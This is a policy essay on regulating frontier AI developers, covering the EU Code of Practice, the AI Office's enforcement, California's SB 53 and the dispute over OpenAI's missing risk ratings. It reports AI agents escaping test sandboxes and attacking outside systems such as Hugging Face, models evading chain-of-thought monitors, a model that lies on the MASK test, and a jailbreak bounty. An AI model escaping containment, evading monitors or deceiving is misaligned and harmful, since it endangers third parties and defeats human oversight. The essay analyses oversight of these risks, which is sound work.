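Frontier developers have a harder time involving affected people, because they often cannot tell in advance whom a general-purpose model will affect. The developer of a hiring tool can invite job applicants, but a company training a model that will write code, answer medical questions and help students has no such obvious group to invite. Kallina and colleagues leave open how involvement should work in such cases. Companies that build specific products on these models may be better able to find the right people, but they cannot change how the developer trained the underlying model.

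Ullstein and colleagues give two examples of outside involvement at frontier developers. In one, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with OpenAI in 2023 to survey a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about which AI risks mattered most to them. Six of them then attended a round table with the company. Asking people which risks matter most falls short of letting them decide how a model should behave. The survey also took place before the EU adopted the AI Act, and Americans alone could not represent the users of a product sold worldwide.

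The other example is Anthropic's test of the classifiers that block dangerous requests, which it had developed under its own voluntary policy. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders, from professors to newcomers, to look for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works across many different questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Ullstein and colleagues count this as participation but wonder whether it was closer to outsourced technical work. The outsiders could show Anthropic where its safeguards failed, which may well have made the system safer, but they had no say in what the model should refuse to answer.

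## The EU Code of Practice at the largest AI developers

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Most of the chapter concerns the work of the developer's own staff, from the start of training until the company retires the model. A frontier developer may consult the public to learn about a risk, but it may also rely on literature reviews or expert interviews.

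Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, but gives little detail. Thirteen independent experts took eleven months to draft a Code that supplies the detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. More than a thousand people from industry, universities, governments and civil society took part, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025).

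In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that developers who sign the code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those who prove their compliance in other ways. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act.

### What a developer has to do, and when

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A developer starts by writing a safety framework. For each serious risk, the framework must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, and the framework must estimate when a model will reach the next tier.

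In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, the tier for cyberattacks covers any model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. An engineer can test for that more easily than for "significant cyber capability".

During development, the company runs light evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" chosen in advance. METR's template suggests running them after every doubling of effective training compute, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or more staff get access to it. A model whose effective compute grew tenfold would pass three doublings, so engineers would have three chances to notice a dangerous ability before training ended. If a light evaluation finds something worrying, the company has to examine the model more thoroughly.

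Before releasing a model, the developer must complete a full risk assessment. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it works out how harm could happen, tests the model with the best available methods, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

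The developer then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. Suppose the model solves half of the six-hour hacking challenges but fails most of the eight-hour ones. It is below METR's example tier, but the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, and customers may later connect it to better tools. A careful developer would treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

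If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This resembles the pause that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026, six months after the Act's duties began. Because Anthropic signed the Code, it is still committed to not proceeding with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, but it makes that judgment using criteria it wrote. In some other industries, regulators set the limit. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), gives the example of American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

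The developer must generally use independent evaluators before release, and if it uses none, it must justify this to the AI Office. After release, it must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Many of these duties don't apply to models that the developer can show are no riskier than an existing one.

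| Stage | Developer's work | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Safety framework; light evaluations at trigger points | The full framework, within five business days of its approval |
| Before release | Full risk assessment, outside evaluation, decision whether to proceed | A report on the model by the release date, with a possible extension |
| After release | Monitoring, access for outside evaluators, new assessments | An updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
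| After a serious incident | Investigation of the causes | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; a final one within 60 days of resolving it |

The report on the model must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and resources the testers had. The description of testing conditions matters for crowding out, because a company that gave its testers three days would have to disclose that to a regulator.

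However, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the developer's reasons for going ahead but need not include its test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

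These rules would have changed some of the disputes of 2025. Google published its detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three months after releasing the model. Under the Code, it would have had to send one to the AI Office within three weeks at most, if the "experimental" March version counted as being on the European market. OpenAI justified not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model". To avoid a report under the Code, it would have had to show, among other things, that the model scored no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model already considered safe.

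The public might still not have learned more, though, because developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. The Code therefore gives researchers, journalists and rival companies less help than a public promise does in checking what a developer has done.

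### Named people with time and money

Commitment 8 comes closest to addressing crowding out directly. It requires a developer to decide who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company, and to give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Only two of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied had shown publicly that their trust and safety teams had resources or authority. Many developers may therefore have had something to change.

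Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that will normally satisfy the Code's requirements on responsibilities. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the risk management system is adequate.

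Separating the risk officer from the product side should help when a launch is near, because a delay won't make the person checking the assessment miss a target. But Commitment 8 gives the risk officer no veto. A board could appoint one, hear the officer's warning and release the model anyway, as long as the company judged the risks acceptable.

The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation. If a safety team asks for 1,000 chips for a month of testing and gets 200 for a week, the company can call either amount appropriate. The AI Office could dispute that only if it knew what the tests required. In October 2026, almost fifteen months after the duties began, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment. It focuses on who is responsible, which it finds most in need of clarification,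 and covers resources more briefly.

### How much of it was new?

Two analyses from July 2025 appear to disagree about how far the Code goes beyond what companies already do. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found such passages from at least five companies. CSET, however, judged that the final version of the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

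Both can be right. Suppose there are twelve companies and ten measures, and five companies already follow each measure. Every measure has good precedent, but the average company follows only about four of the ten. Similarly, in the comparison of twelve safety frameworks that Stelling also led, even the best company fell well short of its peers' combined best practice. A rule made up entirely of existing practices could therefore still require a lot of new work from most developers.

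The two groups also measured different things. Stelling and colleagues looked for passages in company policies that were relevant to each measure, but a relevant passage can fall short of the measure, and they did not assess compliance. Their study used the third draft, which had sixteen safety commitments; the final version has ten. CSET relied partly on earlier assessments of what companies did. One of these found that fewer than half of the companies it reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

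The Code's two main documents resemble ones companies already knew. The framework is similar to a published safety framework, and the report on each model is similar to a system card. Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office writing in a personal capacity, describes the Code as mostly giving legal weight to norms that were already emerging. She says it adds detail about what developers must test, when, and how they must record it.

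In AI Frontiers, Papadatos, who had commented on the Code during its drafting, identified larger changes. He found that no company's framework fully covered the four compulsory risks. Anthropic's omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. He also thought that working out how harm might happen and estimating its probability would be a major advance, because companies usually just compared test scores with a capability threshold. A high score in biology shows what a model knows, but estimating risk also requires considering who could get access to the model, what else they would need and how well the safeguards would stop them.

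It is unclear how much better the resulting decisions will be. The Code allows a developer to give its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". Choosing that word requires some thought about probability and harm, but a team can do it in a few minutes to justify a release that managers have already approved.

### Signers, a partial signer and Meta

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

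If signing made a large visible difference, signatories should do better than the others in the Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026.

| Developer | Safety chapter | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | C |
| Meta | Refused | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | Not on the list | D− |
| Mistral | Signed | F |
| xAI | Signed this chapter only | F |
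| DeepSeek | Not on the list | F |

Meta, which did not sign the Code, scored higher than two companies that did. The three highest-scoring companies had all signed, but they were also among those that had published safety policies the longest, so they probably had less to change and less reason to refuse. The grades also cover much more than the Code does, and they use evidence from before the AI Office had enforcement powers.

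xAI is an interesting case because it accepted the safety chapter and turned down the other two. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) dates its announcement to 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began. Its choice suggests that a developer can object to the EU's rules on copyright or transparency without finding the safety duties too burdensome. It could also mean that xAI expected the safety chapter to cost it little. A failing grade a year later is more consistent with the second explanation, but doesn't prove it.

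Mistral would be a good test if the Code had led it to write its first framework. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a signatory has to show its framework to the AI Office but may not have to publish it. Mistral also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so its low grade could mean that it does little safety work or that it does more than it discloses.

Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code, with the signatories can show only the effect of signing, which is probably smaller than the effect of the law. Article 55 of the Act applies to Meta as much as to Google, and the Commission can use the Code as a guide to how thorough an alternative way of complying should be. If Meta had added loss of control to its framework after 2025, the Act could still have caused that change.

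### Other explanations for changes in frameworks

The best public sign of change since the Code is that five companies have published fuller frameworks, by the Future of Life Institute's count. But California's SB 53 took effect only five months after the EU's duties began, and the models became much more capable in the meantime. A company that found its model could carry out serious cyberattacks might have expanded its framework's section on them without any law.

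METR's template helps separate some of these causes because it marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. The November version added SB 53 as a source, along with a section on reporting risks from models that a company uses internally. So if a developer began writing such reports at the end of 2025, California's law is a more likely cause than the EU Code.

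The Code requires every signatory to assess manipulation, while SB 53 covers catastrophes such as mass deaths and does not list manipulation among them. If several developers that had ignored manipulation before July 2025 began testing for it soon afterwards, that would be fairly good evidence that the Code influenced them. The evidence would be stronger if their system cards described new experiments and a safeguard that changed as a result, since adding a heading to a framework takes almost no effort.

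Comparing versions of a company's best-known policy can also mislead. Anthropic meets some of its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so a reader who tracked only its Responsible Scaling Policy would see a promise disappear and might miss a legal duty added elsewhere. The AI Office has more information because signatories must give it a record of every change to their framework, with the reasons for it. At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether they followed the framework and explain any failures.

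The grace period makes the first year especially hard to interpret. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepts that signatories may need time to carry out every measure, and gives cybersecurity as an example. A developer that had changed little by early 2026 might have been slow to comply or partway through a two-year security project.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for ignoring a request for information even if its model is safe (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

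The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the requests as a clear change from the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. His firm represents AI developers in Europe, so he saw both periods from their side.

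Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can make a second request and then impose a fine.

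The question about recommendations is useful because a company can hire an excellent evaluator, file the report and change nothing. The answer should show whether this happened. It would be more informative if the AI Office also asked when the company received each recommendation, decided what to do and released the model.

The AI Office soon had something more specific to investigate. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into the systems of other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

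Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Enforcement powers therefore let the AI Office press for information that voluntary cooperation had not produced. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents.

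The answers could become the best before-and-after evidence about frontier developers, since the AI Office can compare them with the same companies' frameworks, model reports and incident reports. However, they would be better evidence of the effect of the incidents than of the effect of the law, because a company whose agent has just attacked strangers has many reasons besides the law to improve its test environment.

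On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after enforcement began, its known results were these requests, the companies' replies and the reported prospect of formal investigations.

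Developers' replies will be harder to check than to obtain. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a developer could report weak tests accurately and in detail, and the AI Office might not notice what was missing.

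### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The AI Act exempts research, which poses a legal problem for the possible investigations. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover the incidents because both happened during testing. However, Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans argue the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

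The Code's wording favours the Commission. It covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and lists AI models among the "insider threats" that a developer's security may have to guard against. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, that life begins when the large training run starts. But a voluntary Code cannot extend the Act, and Papadatos argued in AI Frontiers that the Act does not cover models trained and used only for internal research. The outcome may depend on whether the models involved were on the European market or being developed for it.

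If the lawyers are right, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months under few European rules and begin its full risk assessment only when it planned a release. The Act would still affect what customers receive, but it would not cover accidents that happen before release. This is a large gap because developers increasingly use their own models to write code and do research.

If the Commission is right, companies might respond by testing less, because a model being tested for hacking ability could hack someone during the test. Coglianese and Lazer described this incentive. The AI Office could reduce it by penalising weak containment and slow reporting while treating the discovery of a dangerous ability as a success. The Code already takes a step in that direction by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

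### Does the paperwork take safety staff away from safety?

Developers can object that writing the Code's reports will take staff away from testing models. The AI industry made a broader complaint in 2025, when 46 chief executives asked the EU to delay its rules for general-purpose models by two years. No public record shows how many hours safety staff now spend on the Code.

If each report on a model took six people four weeks, a developer that released five models a year would spend 120 weeks of work on reports, equivalent to a little under three full-time employees. That would take up just over 1% of staff time at a company with 200 safety staff, but more than a quarter at a company with ten.

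Annual figures understate the problem because the report is due at release, when the same experts are finishing their tests. Taking six of them away for the last four weeks could seriously damage testing even at a large company. Managers can avoid this by hiring people to write the report or by starting it earlier. The safety team can cite the Code's requirement for adequate resources to argue for both, but a company determined to keep its release date and its budget can still let testing suffer.

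Samwald and colleagues tried to limit duplication. A developer can refer to reports it has already given the AI Office, cover several related models in one document and reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate. Small companies can provide less detail. Much of the required content is test results and reasoning that a careful developer would record anyway. The objection is strongest where staff have to rewrite the same results in different formats for the EU, California and the public. Regulators could fix this by accepting each other's forms.

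### Models withheld from Europe

Prović cites companies' threats to delay European releases as one reason the AI Office needs expert staff and political support. CSET thought developers were unlikely to train different models for different places just to escape the Act, because training is so expensive. That expense is a good reason to expect the Code to improve models worldwide, but a company can still release the same model in America first and in Europe later.

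Delaying a release only in Europe costs a developer much less than delaying it everywhere. In the earlier penalty calculation, releasing four weeks early was worth about $385 million to a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. If a fifth of that revenue comes from Europe, waiting four weeks for the risk assessment there alone costs about $77 million. The company would still carry out the assessment and could fix any fault it found for everyone, but customers elsewhere would already have used the model for four weeks.

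A model may be unavailable in Europe for reasons other than the AI Act. In July 2024, a year before the Code, Meta announced that it would not release a multimodal Llama model in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in 2026 at the American government's request, so most Europeans would have had to wait regardless of EU law. Companies may also blame regulation for delays caused more by a chip shortage or an unfinished translation.

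Researchers would need release dates in each region and the company's reasons at the time to find out what the Code contributes. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU.

Europeans lose out when a useful model arrives late, such as one that can find software faults criminals are already exploiting. They benefit if the developer uses the delay to find and repair a serious fault in the model, but not if it only completes a form. The AI Office should therefore ask what testing the developer did during the delay and what it changed.

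## California's SB 53 and OpenAI's missing risk ratings

OpenAI uses one public document, its Frontier Governance Framework, for both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. For the EU, the document summarizes a fuller version that the AI Office receives, but under SB 53 it is the safety framework that OpenAI must follow. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by ignoring part of the framework.

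### A law that enforces a company's own rules

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted in Counsel Stack, 2025). The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or the length of any test. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

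When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put this in a system card. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This appears to let a company change a rule, release a model under the new version and tell the public up to a month later.

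*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, but gives government bodies powers to check their claims.

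The contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The contributors do not think SB 53 is enough, and they want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

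So far the state has trusted developers more than it has checked their work. Earlier proposals included third-party audits, but the final law left them out, according to the law firm Steptoe. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature gave transparency as its aim and said safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Someone still has to compare what the companies publish with what they promised, as the Midas Project did in OpenAI's case.

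### What OpenAI promised in May 2026

OpenAI already had a voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the new document applied relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers 1 to 3 for three of them. In the loss-of-control category, a tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but performs worse than human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. A tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought,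 the reasoning it writes out before answering. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's accusation and describes the framework as a promise to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards mentions the tiers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said companies are free to choose their rules but then "have to follow through". OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

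The framework is less definite than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details" of its assessments, which need not include a tier for every model. It had no manipulation rating to publish because it was still working out how to assess that risk and had defined no tiers for it. Nolan and Forlini also say OpenAI committed to different safeguards at each tier, but in the published framework OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards and doesn't link them to particular tiers.

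The Midas Project still has a reasonable case on the other three categories. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says without qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category before deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI's staff did for these models. If they reviewed the tiers and reached ratings, omitting those ratings may have breached the duty to publish a summary of the results. If they never looked at the tiers, OpenAI may have failed to follow its framework. If they decided that tiers were not practicable for these models, OpenAI may have complied.

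### What the missing ratings would have added

A rating for cyber offence would have added little. OpenAI had already rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan and Forlini, that level means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. This is very close to tier 3 in the newer document, so a reader can work out the likely rating.

Nobody can do the same for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. OpenAI did run relevant tests, and it reported in Astra's system card that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that testers had told them to try. The evasion seemed largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and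 security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

These results bear directly on whether Astra belongs in tier 1 or tier 2, since a tier 2 model can "reliably" evade monitoring. The missing rating matters because publishing one would have required OpenAI to decide whether evasion under those conditions was reliable enough to count, and outside researchers could then have disputed its answer.

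But a rating might not have made the model any safer. OpenAI could have run the same tests, added "tier 1" to the system card and released Astra on the same day. Even a tier 2 rating would not have triggered a specific safeguard under the public framework. SB 53 turned OpenAI's statement into a commitment outsiders could hold it to, and within months they noticed the missing rating. No comparable evidence shows that the framework changed how OpenAI tested its models. To find out, an investigator would need the test plans from before and after May, and any record of staff discussing the tiers before a launch.

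### The attorney general used older laws

There is no public sign that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted on the missing ratings. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, but as part of its investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The office also said, in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

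In November, Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws behind those two claims but not SB 53. Part of Bonta's argument still resembles the Midas Project's, since he alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

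The choice of laws is understandable. SB 53 had not even required OpenAI to report the July incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law's main duty is also only as strict as the framework the developer wrote. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on that framework, so careful drafting will not defeat it if OpenAI's testing endangered other people's computers.

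### Does a duty to follow your own rules reward vague rules?

Suppose one company promises at least 20 days of testing and another promises "sufficient" testing. The first releases a model after 12 days of testing and the second after three. Anyone who learns the dates can show that the first company broke its promise. To prove a case against the second, the state would need experts to testify that three days were not sufficient, and the company would find experts who disagreed. The law could therefore punish the first company and not the second, even though the first tested for four times as long.

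Past disputes suggest that wording does make this kind of difference. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several from the Midas Project's own monitoring, so it gives the accuser's side.

| Company's rule | What the company did | How it explained this |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released a coding model that scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The threshold did not apply to a model made for coding |
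| Google: run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | Released an updated Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode with more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test | Earlier evaluations still applied, and further ones had shown the update was safe |
| OpenAI: add safeguards against misaligned behaviour when a model has high cyber capability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first such model, without all of them | The safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods |

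Only xAI had committed to a specific number, so anyone could see that its model had missed it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework meant. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. Gallagher points out that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure the long-range autonomy on which its defence relied. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the question before the release.

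xAI's number may also have had some effect. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49%, just inside the limit. Perhaps the threshold pushed its engineers to make the model more honest. They may also have worked on the test score alone, or been lucky, and a score one point under the line fits any of these explanations.

xAI broke its rule in 2025, before SB 53 applied, and it had no fine to fear. If the law rewards vagueness, the signs should be in what companies wrote once they knew their frameworks would be binding. Anthropic offers the clearest example. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and did not use its much more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy for the purpose. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's most specific promises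 therefore stayed outside the law, and two months later it removed one of them, the commitment to pause.

OpenAI's behaviour looks similar. The dispute in February concerned its Preparedness Framework, but in May OpenAI named a different document as the one SB 53 requires it to follow. That document leaves much to OpenAI's discretion. For instance, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations. Still, the timing has an innocent explanation, since the EU's enforcement powers were about to begin and OpenAI wanted one document for several laws. A company that often revises its research policy may also reasonably prefer not to make every draft legally binding.

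Some changes strengthened the frameworks. OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control, which the Midas Project says its voluntary policy does not assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts, although its reviewers judged these attempts far from adequate. OpenAI also promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. SB 53 makes that promise binding, even if OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

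I think the law has led companies to write about more kinds of risk and discouraged them from making precise promises about any one of them. This is tentative, because the evidence comes from a few companies and the EU's Code explains some of the increase. OpenAI probably included manipulation because the Code requires it, and that category is also the least detailed, with a definition but no tiers.

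Strict rules can also put pressure on the people who interpret safety tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the people interpreting unclear results worked for a company that badly needed them to find no dangerous capabilities. A vague rule puts less pressure on them because less depends on what they find.

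Gallagher proposes that someone other than the AI companies write the standards. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules that companies' auditors apply. She cites Dean Ball, the adviser to the Carnegie report who has since joined OpenAI. Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument is strong for technical thresholds.

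Lack of technical expertise is a much weaker objection to rules about procedure. A legislature doesn't need to know what a tier 2 model looks like to require a developer to publish a tier for every model it releases, name the person who approved the tier and say which safeguard follows from it. Such a rule would have quickly settled the argument about OpenAI's system cards while leaving every definition to OpenAI. Developers could still define the tiers too generously, but other experts would be able to see the definitions.

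### What employees can report

Only OpenAI's staff know whether anyone considered the tiers before Astra's release. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The protection now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

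A safety tester at OpenAI would probably qualify, but a product engineer who overheard managers cutting the tester's schedule from a month to a week might not, even though the engineer could be the better witness to crowding out. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But vague frameworks weaken that protection too, because they leave employees with fewer breaches to report.

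From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly, anonymised account of employees' reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The numbers will be hard to interpret, because a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong, that employees were afraid to report, or that those who saw the problem did not qualify for protection. The account would be more useful if it also described what the state did with each kind of report.

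### Auditors who work inside the company

Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has served as a model for the laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois has added the yearly audits that California dropped. An Illinois auditor could ask OpenAI for the records behind its three releases and find out whether staff had used the tiers. But the auditor would arrive after the models were on sale and would check OpenAI against OpenAI's own wording. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

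On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a more intrusive bill in California, Assembly Bill 1, which would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, sums it up as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the threshold for covered models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk.

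Bonta is co-sponsoring the bill, which suggests he finds his existing powers too weak. Mowshowitz strongly supports it and reports that some OpenAI employees do too. The company had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Permanent evaluators could see crowding out while it happens. If a developer planned four weeks of tests for a model and managers cut them to one after a rival's launch, a yearly auditor might find a tidy report of one week's tests and no trace of the original plan. An on-site evaluator would know about the cut and could ask what the testers had dropped. The evaluator could also watch staff decide that a result didn't count as "reliable" evasion, the kind of judgment Karnofsky described people making under pressure.

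Kroll and colleagues warned that a critic needs independence and influence as well as information, so placing an evaluator inside the company is not enough. An evaluator who depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable, and one who shares an office with the safety team for years may come to see its problems as the team does. The evaluator would also need the power to delay a launch, or at least to alert the state beforehand.

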